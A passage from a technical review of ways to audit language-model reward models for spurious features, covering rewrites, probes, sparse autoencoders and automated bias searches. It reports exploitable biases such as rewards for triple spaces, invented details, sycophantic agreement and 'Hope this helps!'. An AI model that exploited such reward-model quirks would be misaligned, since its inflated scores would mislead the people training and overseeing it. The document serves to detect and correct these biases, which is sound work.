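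The flip rate is a weaker measure of reliance than the average effect. A 1-point change in score reverses a preference only if the gap is below 1 point, so a reward model will have higher flip rates on closely matched responses even if its reliance is the same. When a rewrite doesn't flip the preference (a semifactual), the score might not have changed, might have changed too little, or might have moved the other way. The rewriting instructions tell GPT-4o to make the response better or worse than its competitor as well as to change the attribute, so a high flip rate for clarity might partly reflect a general drop in quality.

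The instruction to focus on the relevant words limits this problem. On a dataset of requests for help, all 15 rewrites of at least one response reversed the preference in 87% of comparisons without the instruction and in 26% with it. When every rewrite of a response reverses the preference, the reversals don't show how the attributes differ in their effect.

A follow-up test came closer to changing a single feature. When GPT-4o rewrote responses such as "What do you mean?" to be less appropriate, it often inserted "the hell". Jiang and colleagues collected 110 pairs of responses with and without the phrase and scored them with five reward models. The rude version scored higher in 75% of pairs with the 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model, and in 51% and 56% with the two smaller ones. With two newer 8-billion-parameter models, it scored higher in 30% and 15% of pairs.

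### Checking the rewrites

An auditor should first check that the rewriter changed only the intended feature, by measuring the features of the rewritten texts as they would for a regression. With double rewriting, the auditor should compare the two rewritten texts with each other, since any difference between them affects the estimate. If the "formal" versions are on average 40 words longer than the "informal" ones, the measured effect of formality includes an effect of length.

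Comparing responses' scores before and after two rewrites shows how much the rewriter's other changes affect the scores. A perfect rewriter would leave the distribution of scores unchanged. Reber and colleagues made this comparison for sentiment in hh-rlhf, using ArmoRM, and the distribution shifted visibly. Such a shift doesn't invalidate a double-rewrite estimate, but it rules out estimating the feature's effect by comparing rewrites with the originals.

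An auditor can also use artificial correlations to check a new audit. The auditor selects subsets of the rewritten responses in which the feature is increasingly correlated with something else, such as spelling errors, and recomputes the estimate on each. If the estimate moves steadily as the correlation increases, the rewriter's errors probably aren't cancelling. The check needs no further rewriting or scoring, but it can't detect changes that always accompany the feature, because those affect every subset alike.

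More precise instructions can improve the rewrites. In *RewardExplainer*, a language model first checks whether a behaviour distinguishes two responses and quotes the passages that show it. The rewriter then uses those passages to guide its edits. On a scale from 1 to 10, one LLM judge gave these guided edits an average of 9.60 for adding a behaviour and 9.32 for removing it, compared with 9.38 and 7.97 for edits made with a simple instruction. Removing a behaviour seems harder than adding one, and guidance seems to help more with it. The comparison somewhat favours the guided method, which first discards behaviours that don't clearly distinguish the two responses. The judge was also the same model as the rewriter, though a second judge from the same company gave similar scores.

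High ratings don't guarantee that only one thing changed. One example from the same evaluation tests whether a reward model favours responses that ask which type of wave the user means. The rewriter added this behaviour to one response by replacing an irrelevant question about waves on the moon with a relevant one, and the score rose by 2.47 points. It removed the behaviour from the other response by deleting only the last sentence, and the score fell by 0.31. The larger change probably includes a reward for dropping the irrelevant question.

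Testing both directions exposes many such cases. In *RewardExplainer*'s results for FsfairX, the best set of proposed behaviours moved the reward as predicted in 65% of cases when the rewriter added them, in 59% when it removed them, and in 48% both ways. About a quarter of the behaviours that passed when added therefore failed when removed, and an auditor who only added features would have accepted them. The two directions can also disagree without a rewriting error, because the ATT and the ATU can differ when a reward model responds to the feature differently in different texts.

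Finally, the auditor should repeat the test with rewriters from different providers. Fein and colleagues found that reward models favour the styles of particular language models. Lamparth and colleagues list other reported biases that a rewriter could trigger by accident, such as preferences for redundant whitespace and invented supporting details. If one rewriter invents a detail whenever it makes an answer more confident, rewriting twice will count the reward for that detail as a reward for confidence. A second rewriter may not add such details. Reber, Jiang, Bharadwaj and their colleagues all used GPT-4o for their main results, and *RewardExplainer* used other OpenAI models, so these studies don't show how much the estimates depend on the provider.

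The cost of rewriting is unlikely to be an obstacle, since Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. If two rewriters give effects of 0.8 and 0.2 points, each with a standard error of 0.1, the auditor should read the pairs of responses to find out what else each rewriter changed before reporting either number.

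## Looking for features inside the reward model

An auditor who has the reward model's weights can change the network's internal state instead of the text, which avoids a rewriter's unwanted changes.

Internal methods show what the reward model represents about a response, and an auditor can remove part of that representation to test whether the score depends on it. Once the auditor has found how the model represents hedging, for example, they can run the same test on any response without rewriting it. These methods can also show whether the model represents a feature in one way or several, which affects how hard the reliance is to remove. Their main limitation is that auditors can't use them if the developer keeps the weights secret.

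### Decoding a feature and using it

As a language model reads text, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Most reward models compute the score from the final layer's hidden state at the end of the response, $h$, using a linear reward head:

$$r = w^{\top}h + b.$$

A feature is decodable if someone can work out its value from the model's hidden state. Decodability is weak evidence that the reward model relies on the feature. A language model has to represent formatting and tone to predict the next word, so the hidden states of a reward model built from one carry a lot of information that the reward head may not use.

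Fein and colleagues test for both decodability and use. They collect hidden states $h^+$ from responses that have a feature and $h^-$ from responses that lack it. Their probe is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

$$p = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}\rVert}.$$

They then remove the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe, an operation called null-space projection:

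$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p.$$

Setting α to 1 removes that part completely. With a linear reward head, the new score is

$$r_{\text{null}} = r - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)(w^{\top}p).$$

Removing the feature changes the score by the product of the response's position along the probe direction and the reward head's weight on that direction. If that weight is zero, removing the feature doesn't change the score, even if the probe decodes it perfectly.

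Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, the first for correctness and the second for verbosity, and the reward head is $w = (1, -0.5)$ with $b = 0$. The difference between the hidden states of the two correct answers below gives the probe $p = (0, 1)$.

| Response | Hidden state | Score | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, correct | (3, 1) | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Verbose, correct | (3, 3) | 1.5 | 3.0 |
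| Concise, incorrect | (2.4, 1) | 1.9 | 2.4 |

The incorrect answer scores higher than the verbose correct one before the removal, but lower than both correct answers afterwards. If the reward head were (1, 0) instead, the second number would still indicate verbosity, but the scores would be 3.0, 3.0 and 2.4 even before the removal.

Full removal at the final layer always closes the average score gap on the responses used to build the probe, because that gap is $w^{\top}(\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-})$ and the projection sets $\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}$ to zero. A closed gap on those responses is no evidence that the method works, so the auditor has to test the probe on other responses and check what else changes.

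### Length in five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested three reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from AllenAI, and the older OpenAssistant model. For the length test, a small open language model attempted each GSM8K problem 100 times. The researchers kept one correct and one incorrect attempt per problem, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The same language model then rewrote each correct answer to be more verbose, and these versions averaged 477 words.

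The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one, before and after removal of the length probe.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
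| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

All four newer models were less accurate when the correct answer was verbose, and AllenAI's model lost 25 points. The OpenAssistant model was mostly choosing the longer response, since its accuracy was 83.7% on verbose answers but at chance on concise ones. Removing the probe eliminated its advantage on verbose answers and restored most of the accuracy that three of the newer models had lost. The gain for the Llama-based Skywork model was not statistically significant.

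The probe may also capture other things that the rewrite changed, such as a more explanatory tone.

RewardBench 2, which covers safety, reasoning and chat, provides a harder test because it includes text from outside mathematics. Removing the same probe lowered the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 for the OpenAssistant model, but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 for AllenAI's model. Fein and colleagues interpret small increases like this as undoing an excessive penalty on length. But the correlation was already positive before the probe was removed, so a reward model can penalise verbose mathematics answers while its scores rise with length on a broader set of text. Average accuracy on the benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

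For best-of-N selection on AlpacaEval, they built new probes by comparing the two longest of 64 responses to each prompt with the two shortest. Removing these probes reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation between length and reward from 0.10 to 0.04. However, probes built from natural responses also capture differences in content. In a similar test on GSM8K, the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, with almost all of the gain coming from the OpenAssistant model.

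### Hedging, confidence and position

To test for a bias against hedging, Fein and colleagues compared direct answers with the same answers beginning with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Across four sets of questions, hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the OpenAssistant model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. Removing the hedging probe brought the effect to within 4 points of zero for every model.

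A good reward model should take hedging into account, because a hedged wrong answer is better than a confident one. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the Llama-based Skywork model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer in 0.7% of pairs before the removal and 60.2% after it.

The removal can also strongly reverse a model's preference instead of neutralizing it. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the smallest Skywork model preferred the hedged wrong answer in 2.9% of pairs before the projection and 82.9% after it. That may be desirable for wrong answers, but it means that a reward model's score can still depend heavily on a feature after the projection.

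Sometimes the direction carries useful information as well as a bias. Another test added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers, then checked whether each reward model favored higher confidence on the questions it could answer. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Qwen-based Skywork model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based one. Removing only half of the component (α = 0.5) left the Llama-based model's correlation almost unchanged.

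The order of the answer options also affected all five models. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the OpenAssistant model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 27.7 points across the four positions of the correct answer. Removing the position probes reduced this to 4.3 points. The Llama-based Skywork model's standard deviation was 7.6 points before the removal and 7.7 after.

### Biases that resist a linear fix

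Fein and colleagues classify length, hedging and position as low-complexity biases, for which removing a few directions is a useful fix. Optimisation may then shift to another feature. They classify agreement with the user and sensitivity to particular language models' styles as high-complexity biases, which resist this fix.

To test for agreement with the user, they added the user's suggested answer to each question and kept only the questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the five models favored it in 24% to 63% of cases.

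Removing an agreement probe reduced both harmful and helpful agreement. On BigBench, a collection of varied tasks, the larger Qwen-based Skywork model's agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. Its agreement with correct suggestions on questions it got wrong by itself also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

To measure sensitivity to style, they calculated how predictable each response was to one language model compared with a panel of nine others, and correlated this relative predictability with the reward across 4,800 responses. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but some were much larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text that was unusually predictable to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Part of this correlation could reflect the quality of the responses.

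One can also test how many directions carry a feature by training a linear classifier to separate two groups of hidden states, removing the direction it finds, and training another classifier on what is left. A classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Feature | First classifier, range over five models | After removing one direction |
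|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.51 to 0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81 to 1.00 | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| Agreement with a wrong user or a right user | 0.49 to 0.77 | 0.38 to 0.53 |
| Style | 0.66 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.62 |

For agreement, the classifier mostly fails to distinguish siding with a user who is wrong from siding with one who is right, which helps explain why the probe removed both. The evidence on style is weaker. A linear classifier detects style less reliably than length, but after one direction is removed, it does about as badly on style as on hedging. Length remains detectable at 0.77 in the smallest Skywork model, so that model must represent length along more than one direction.

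### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only test a feature that someone has already named and collected examples of. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then to reconstruct the hidden state from that list. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, use the version

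$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\right), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}},$$

where $x$ is the hidden state and TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the others to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat x$. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one unit. Each unit also has a direction of its own, given by a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, so the reconstruction is a constant plus a sum of the active units' directions. Because only a few units can be active at once, many of them come to respond to a single recognisable property of the text.

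They built a reward model on top of such units, with the score $r = \sum_i w_i z_i$. An auditor can calculate each unit's contribution by multiplying its activation $z_i$ by its weight $w_i$. For example, one unit with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming. But the design discards the second half of the language model's layers and trains a new reward head, so auditors can't use it to explain the scores of an existing reward model.

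*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to existing reward models, using input changes that reverse a preference without changing the substance of the responses. Some are paraphrases, and others add a warning to the better response and a reassurance to the worse one. A small classifier distinguished altered pairs from ordinary ones much better when given the autoencoder's units than when given the raw hidden states, where the difference was nearly invisible. The autoencoder computes its units from the hidden states, so it can't add information, but it can make a pattern easier for a simple classifier to find. That helps with detection but doesn't show that the reward model uses the same units.

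### How SteerRM finds formatting

*SteerRM* uses ready-made sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, to study six reward models built on it. The autoencoders have 131,072 units per layer. The method compares the Markdown and plain-text versions of 500 responses to find the units that respond to formatting.

For each unit $j$ and each pair, it averages the unit's activation over the tokens in each version and subtracts the plain version's average from the Markdown version's. The mean of these differences measures how strongly the unit responds to formatting, and their variance measures how inconsistently. After rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 across all units, the method computes

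$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\bar\mu_j}{\bar\sigma_j + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar\mu_j$ is the rescaled mean, $\bar\sigma_j$ is the rescaled variability and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A unit with a mean of 0.6 and a variability of 0.2 scores about 3, while one with a mean of 0.9 and a variability of 0.6 scores about 1.5. The method therefore favors a moderate but consistent response over a strong but erratic one. It selects the ten highest-scoring units that are more active on Markdown.

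The choice of units depends on having enough pairs. Three of the ten units selected with 50 pairs matched those selected with 500, compared with nine of the ten selected with 1,000.

Most of the 100 highest-scoring units were in layers 1 to 3. *SteerRM* concludes that reward models encode formatting in their early layers, but it searched only layers 0 to 9 of 32. In higher layers, autoencoders trained on the original language model no longer reconstructed the reward model's hidden states well. Formatting may therefore matter in later layers too, perhaps mixed with a judgement about how well organised the answer is.

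Automatically generated descriptions of units can be misleading. One of the selected units responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown, but a language model described it as responding to passages that highlight key attributes of items. An auditor searching the descriptions for "formatting" would have missed the unit.

*SteerRM* tests whether the score depends on the selected units by setting them to zero and replacing the hidden state with the autoencoder's reconstruction. It evaluates the result on RM-Bench, where the better response has the richer formatting in the Easy comparisons and the plainer formatting in the Hard ones. On average, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard comparisons and fell by 5.1 on Easy ones. It fell by about 1 point when both responses had the same formatting. One would expect this pattern if the units raise the score for richer formatting.

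Much of the dependence on style remained, however. Averaged over the six models, the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy shrank from about 42 points to about 30. The remaining gap could come from other units, later layers, or differences in style other than Markdown.

Replacing a hidden state in layers 0 to 9 with its reconstruction changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average, even with every unit left in place. Because of this reconstruction error, an auditor measuring what the formatting units contribute should compare the edited score with the score from an unedited reconstruction, not the original score.

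*SteerRM* also tried subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain hidden states at each layer, without an autoencoder. Overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%, close to chance. The paper takes this as evidence that sparse decomposition is necessary, but the comparison doesn't rule out simpler methods. Subtraction shifts every response by the same amount, even those with no formatting, while a null-space projection removes only as much of the formatting direction as each response contains. Subtracting at successive layers can also remove the same difference several times, because each layer passes much of its hidden state on to the next. In one Skywork model, accuracy fell to 20.8% on Easy comparisons and rose to 81.5% on Hard ones, so the subtraction seems to have replaced a bonus for formatting with a penalty.

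Units found in one reward model can have different effects in another. *SteerRM* found units in a Skywork model and removed the same units from another reward model, Tulu. Accuracy on Hard comparisons rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but accuracy on Easy ones fell from 91.9% to 54.2%, and the overall average dropped by 6.5 points. The two models appear to represent formatting in similar ways but use it differently in scoring.

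### Tying units to named attributes

An ordinary sparse autoencoder may have no unit that corresponds closely to length or confidence. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained one that reserves a unit for each of seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). This autoencoder works on the difference between the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses.

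Two kinds of training signal tie the reserved units to their attributes. One rewards a unit for tracking a measurement of the text, such as the difference in word count. The other, used for every attribute except hedging, uses rewrites to train the unit on which direction means "more" of the attribute. An extra unit absorbs changes that occur in many different rewrites. This makes the confidence unit, for example, less likely to pick up a rewriter's habit of tidying the text.

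On held-out data, the correlation between a reserved unit and its measurement averaged 0.55, compared with 0.26 for the best-matching units in an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Without the text measurements, the reserved units' average fell to 0.17. Without the rewrites, the share of units that moved in the expected direction when a rewriter changed the attribute fell from 99% to 75%. A correlation of 0.55 is still a loose match for attributes that code can measure directly, so the names of these units are approximate.

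To find how the reward head uses an attribute $a$, Liu and colleagues calculate the covariance $C_a$ between the hidden state and the unit's activation across ordinary responses. They then edit the reward head:

$$w_a(\lambda) = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^{\top}C_a}{C_a^{\top}C_a + \epsilon}\,C_a.$$

If we ignore the small constant ε, the new reward at full strength (λ = 1) is uncorrelated with the unit on those responses. The edit therefore removes reliance in the associational sense, including any part due to content that tends to accompany the attribute. A probe built from good counterfactual pairs comes closer to capturing reliance as a causal effect.

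Editing along each unit's own direction in the autoencoder raised average accuracy on three benchmarks of biased comparisons by only 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 points, while editing along the covariance direction raised it by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points. An auditor therefore can't tell which direction in the hidden state affects the score just by knowing which unit tracks an attribute.

Combining edits for several attributes increased the gains to 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. The method selects these edits using only the responses and their scores. It ranks the attributes twice, by how strongly the reward varies with each unit and by how much each edit changes the scores, then adds the two ranks. The selected attributes differed between datasets and reward models, so an audit on one dataset may miss the features that matter most on another.

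The largest gain, 18.0 points, is hard to interpret. In every pair in that benchmark, people preferred the shorter response, and the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown. A reward model that always chose the shorter response would therefore score 100%. The gain shows that the edits weakened the preference for long, formatted answers, but the benchmark can't distinguish a neutral reward model from one that penalises length.

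### Would reading the responses work as well?

An early study of this kind, which a researcher posted to an online forum in 2024, trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of a 7-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model) trained on data from hh-rlhf. It used a quick approximation to shortlist 300 of the 32,000 units in a layer, then removed each of the 300 in turn and measured the change in reward.

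Units that responded to web addresses lowered the score, and units that responded to an exchange of thanks raised it. Tests with edited prompts confirmed both effects. For instance, an answer with a made-up web address scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris. Removing the five most relevant web-address units didn't eliminate this difference, so they explained only part of it.

A commenter asked whether the autoencoders had been worth the effort. Developers already read high-scoring responses, notice that they tend to be longer or more polite, and edit an answer to test whether those traits affect its score. This simpler method might have found the same features, but the study did not compare the two.

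The author conceded that the current version was unlikely to find spurious features reliably across a large dataset, and that some promising units, such as those for film titles and famous names, had produced no useful findings. But the author still argued that units could help explain why one response scores unjustifiably higher than another, by showing which differences between them affect the reward. Units could also reveal mistakes in a hand-made counterfactual. For example, someone who shortens an answer to test the effect of length might also delete its final full stop, and the units would reveal the missing punctuation.

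The objection still holds for finding features, because the study didn't test whether the units reveal anything a careful reader would miss. The point about counterfactuals is more immediately useful. An auditor can run the original and rewritten responses through a sparse autoencoder and look for units whose activations changed unexpectedly. If removing one of those units changes the score, the rewrite probably altered something else that the reward model uses.

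## Searching for features nobody listed in advance

Someone has to think of a feature before they can test it with a regression, a sensitivity analysis or a rewriter, because the feature must be specified as a column, a setting or an instruction. For example, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that has topped the RewardBench 2 ranking, scores some answers higher when their words are separated by three spaces instead of one, which few auditors would have thought to test.

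In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found this preference with an automated search. A language model read scored responses and suggested features in plain English, and a program then tested the suggestions on the reward model. This kind of search needs only the reward model's scores and can go through hundreds of candidates for each type of prompt, including features that no collected response contains. Each result is a short description that a developer can check by reading a few pairs of responses. Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of features either, but they require the model's weights. Wang and colleagues report that their early attempts with them to find undesirable units that raise the reward were less fruitful.

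### From scored responses to candidate features

Wang and colleagues chose 20 topics, such as workplace emails and questions about made-up events, and had language models write prompts for each. They searched each topic separately because a reward model may favour a feature only for certain requests. For example, adding list formatting changed the Skywork model's score by only 0.02 points on average across 512 prompts from a broad mixture, but raised it by 2.30 points on 64 requests for how-to guides.

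The search has five steps:

1. **Propose.** Six open language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model sees several answers to one prompt, sorted by score, and suggests features that separate high scores from low ones. Wang and colleagues reverse the scores it sees, so that it looks for features of seemingly bad answers. They also don't mention reward models, which might lead it to list well-known biases. After merging similar suggestions, 64 remain.
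2. **Test.** A rewriter adds each feature to answers from a batch of 16 or 32 prompts. The program records the average change in reward and how often an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the feature.
3. **Select.** The search keeps 16 candidates that combine a large increase in reward with a low win rate from the judge.
4. **Mutate.** A language model sees each surviving candidate with its past results and proposes four variations. The search then returns to step 2. After five rounds of testing it has considered 320 candidates and keeps 10.
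5. **Validate.** Three rewriters from different companies add the remaining features to answers to new prompts.

In symbols, feature $A$ counts as a bias if

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y_{A=1}) - r(x, y_{A=0})\right] > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad J(A) < 0.5,$$

where $y_{A=1}$ and $y_{A=0}$ are versions of a response to prompt $x$ with and without the feature, and $J(A)$ is the judge's win rate for the version with it, counting a tie as half a win. $R(A)$ is the average treatment effect of the earlier section on rewriting. To save money, Wang and colleagues usually take the original response as $y_{A=0}$, so their estimates come from single rewrites and include any other changes the rewriter makes.

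The search looks for features that raise the reward a lot and have a low win rate. It selects candidates on the Pareto frontier, which are those that no other candidate beats on both objectives. Suppose three features raise the reward by 2.0, 1.0 and 0.8 points and have win rates of 40%, 10% and 30%. The first two are on the frontier because the first raises the reward more and the second has a lower win rate. The third is not, because the second beats it on both.

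### How the search reached triple spaces

The triple-space feature came from a search on questions about political events and figures. One of the sampled answers contained a typo, which led the language model to suggest spelling errors as a feature. Three rounds of changes followed:

| Candidate | Change in reward | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
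| Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two candidates lowered the reward, so a search that kept only features with a positive effect would have dropped them. They probably survived because the judge almost never preferred them, which put them on or near the Pareto frontier. None of the original answers had triple spaces, so a regression on those answers could not have detected the preference.

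In the final test on new prompts, the three rewriters' triple-spaced versions scored 1.27, 1.20 and 1.00 points higher than the originals, while the judge preferred them only 2% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics. The effect ranged from +2.37 points for users seeking support for a conspiracy theory to −3.68 for workplace emails. It was clearly positive on 11 topics and clearly negative on seven. The average of the 20 effects was 0.07 points, so an audit that gave every topic equal weight would have found almost no effect.

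### Separating findings from luck

Testing many features makes it likely that some will appear to matter by chance. If 320 features have no effect and each has a 5% chance of passing a significance test, about 16 will pass. A search makes this worse by keeping the candidates with the largest estimated effects, which tend to be overestimates. Testing those candidates on new prompts removes this bias, because chance results on the old prompts don't affect the new estimates.

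A correction for multiple tests deals with the first. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if the feature had no effect) by the number of tests. It limits the chance of even one false finding. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

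$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,\alpha}{m},$$

and accepts the first $k$ features. Here α is the chosen limit, such as 0.05.

Suppose five features have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.200. Bonferroni multiplies each p-value by five and accepts only the first two features at the 0.05 level. Benjamini–Hochberg compares them in order with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 and accepts the first four. Benjamini–Hochberg is looser, which makes sense when a further experiment will test every accepted feature. Bonferroni is safer when a developer will act on the list directly, for instance by retraining the reward model.

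Wang and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction in validation, then removed duplicates and features that didn't seem undesirable. This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. They tested these again on a third set of prompts to check whether each effect appeared with at least two of the three rewriters. They doubled the middle of the three p-values, which is small only if at least two of them are small, and multiplied the result by 17 to correct for the number of candidates. Ten candidates passed at the 0.01 level for both the reward model and the judge.

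The table shows six of the 17, with results for rewrites by GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in that order.

| Added feature | Change in reward | Judge's win rate | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 | 2%, 2%, 2% | Yes |
| Unsourced quotation from an official | +1.29, +1.24, +1.10 | 18%, 14%, 8% | Yes |
| Claim to learn continuously | +0.84, +0.95, +0.57 | 12%, 11%, 12% | Yes |
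| Encouragement to gather evidence for a conspiracy theory | +1.73, +2.08, −0.17 | 32%, 55%, 11% | Yes |
| Long bullet points in TikTok ideas | +6.37, +0.27, +0.99 | 33%, 18%, 27% | No |
| Ending with "Hope this helps!" | +0.96, +0.93, +0.88 | 50%, 50%, 50% | No |

The long bullet points show why a second and third rewriter matter. GPT-5 mini was the only rewriter used during the search, and its rewrites had the largest effect on reward for 12 of the 17 candidates. Either it makes bigger changes than the other two, or the search partly favored candidates that suit the way it rewrites.

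The count of ten is also slightly generous because Wang and colleagues applied the two-rewriter rule separately to the reward model and the judge. For the encouragement to gather evidence, GPT-5 mini's and Claude's versions raised the reward, but the judge clearly rejected only GPT-5 mini's and Grok's. The same is true of another confirmed feature, a description of mistakes that get people caught. If the rule required both effects from the same two rewriters, eight candidates would pass.

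"Hope this helps!" failed for a different reason. It reliably raised the reward by almost a point, but the judge showed no preference for or against it. A feature that doesn't affect quality should produce this result, so the phrase fits the definition of a spurious feature used here. The search is designed to find features that raise the reward and make the response worse, so it can discard harmless ones that a language model could still learn to add to every answer.

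### Reading past the candidate's wording

The description that survives the search may be a special case of a broader feature. Wang and colleagues noticed that the unsourced quotation appeared in answers to questions about invented events. For example, one original answer said it couldn't provide information about a newspaper's publication history, and the rewriter added a denial from a fictional editor-in-chief, Jane Doe.

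After reading the search's output, the researchers suspected that the reward model favoured invented details in general, so they wrote a new feature description by hand and tested it. Adding plausible but false details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, with a margin of error of 0.51, and the judge preferred the altered version 15.6% of the time. The increase in reward was about twice as large as the one for quotations.

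### Is it better to search in rounds?

A simpler search proposes all the candidates at once, tests them and keeps the best. Wang and colleagues compared this method, which they call best-of-N search, with searches of three and five rounds, each considering 320 candidates per topic. The five-round search did best overall, followed by the three-round search.

But they ran each version only once, and only six topics produced candidates that passed validation. The longer searches also have an advantage unrelated to mutation. They retest surviving candidates on a new batch of prompts each round, so they have more chances to drop candidates that scored well by luck. Retesting the best candidates from the one-round search on as many prompts as the longer searches used would show how much of the improvement comes from mutation.

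### Training a model to explain the scores

*RewardExplainer* uses the results of counterfactual tests to train a language model, the explainer, to propose better candidate features. The explainer first learns to imitate GPT-4o's explanations of why a reward model scored one response above another. It then suggests several explanations for each new pair, and a rewriter tests them in both directions, as described earlier. Explanations that pass in both directions become preferred examples for further training, and some of the others become rejected examples.

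For the reward model FsfairX, 32% of a 4-billion-parameter explainer's suggestions passed both ways after the imitation stage, and 48% passed after the feedback. GPT-4o's suggestions passed 36% of the time. For a small Skywork reward model, the feedback raised the explainer's pass rate from 27% to 41%, compared with 35% for GPT-4o. By this standard, both a general language model and the trained explainer are wrong more often than not about why a reward model chose a response.

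Once trained, the explainer can be applied to new pairs without any rewriting. But it explains differences between two existing responses, so it would be unlikely to suggest triple spaces unless one of them had unusual spacing. Its training feedback also comes from a particular reward model, so a different reward model needs a separately trained explainer. Wang and colleagues' search requires more tests per feature but measures each candidate across many prompts, which gives stronger evidence that the preference is general.

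### Candidates written as code

Plain-language descriptions of a feature leave room for disagreement about whether a response has it. To avoid this, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has a language model write each candidate feature as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The same code then finds the feature in the data and checks whether a rewriter has removed it.

Ravuru and Srivastava designed their method for text classifiers. A language model proposes patterns from examples without seeing their labels. The researchers then use Fisher's exact test to check whether each pattern is associated with a label, apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and repeat the test on held-out data. For the surviving patterns, they check whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often on texts that contain the pattern but whose true label is different. They also edit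 the pattern out of the text and measure how much the prediction changes.

These last two steps make a large difference. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the statistics selected ten patterns. The classifier BERT relied on nine of them, and a related classifier, RoBERTa, relied on six. One of the ten combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of the associated label were ten times as high when this pattern was present, yet neither classifier relied on it. In two sets of film reviews, the method tested 13 words or phrases that strongly predicted the label, but removing them while preserving the review's sentiment had no significant effect.

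Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first half of the method on RewardBench 2, comparing the better and worse responses in each subset:

- In Focus, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned form, mostly length and formatting, and they marked the worse response.
- In Safety, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, and nearly every response that contained one had the same label.
- In Math, the strongest signals included an opening in a teaching tone, and in Factuality they included Markdown headings.
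- In Precise IF, which tests exact instruction-following, none of 95 candidates was significant.

They describe these results as recovering known reward-model biases, but they didn't run a reward model in this part of the study. The results show which shortcuts would score well on the benchmark. For instance, a reward model that penalised long, formatted answers could do well on Focus without judging whether the answers stay on topic. The Safety result may not involve a shortcut, since declining a harmful request is often the right answer.

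The code also limits what the method can find. A program can count headings, but it can't easily recognise a condescending tone or an invented fact. Finding nothing in Precise IF could mean that the subset has no such patterns or that short programs can't express them.

### Features in the human choices

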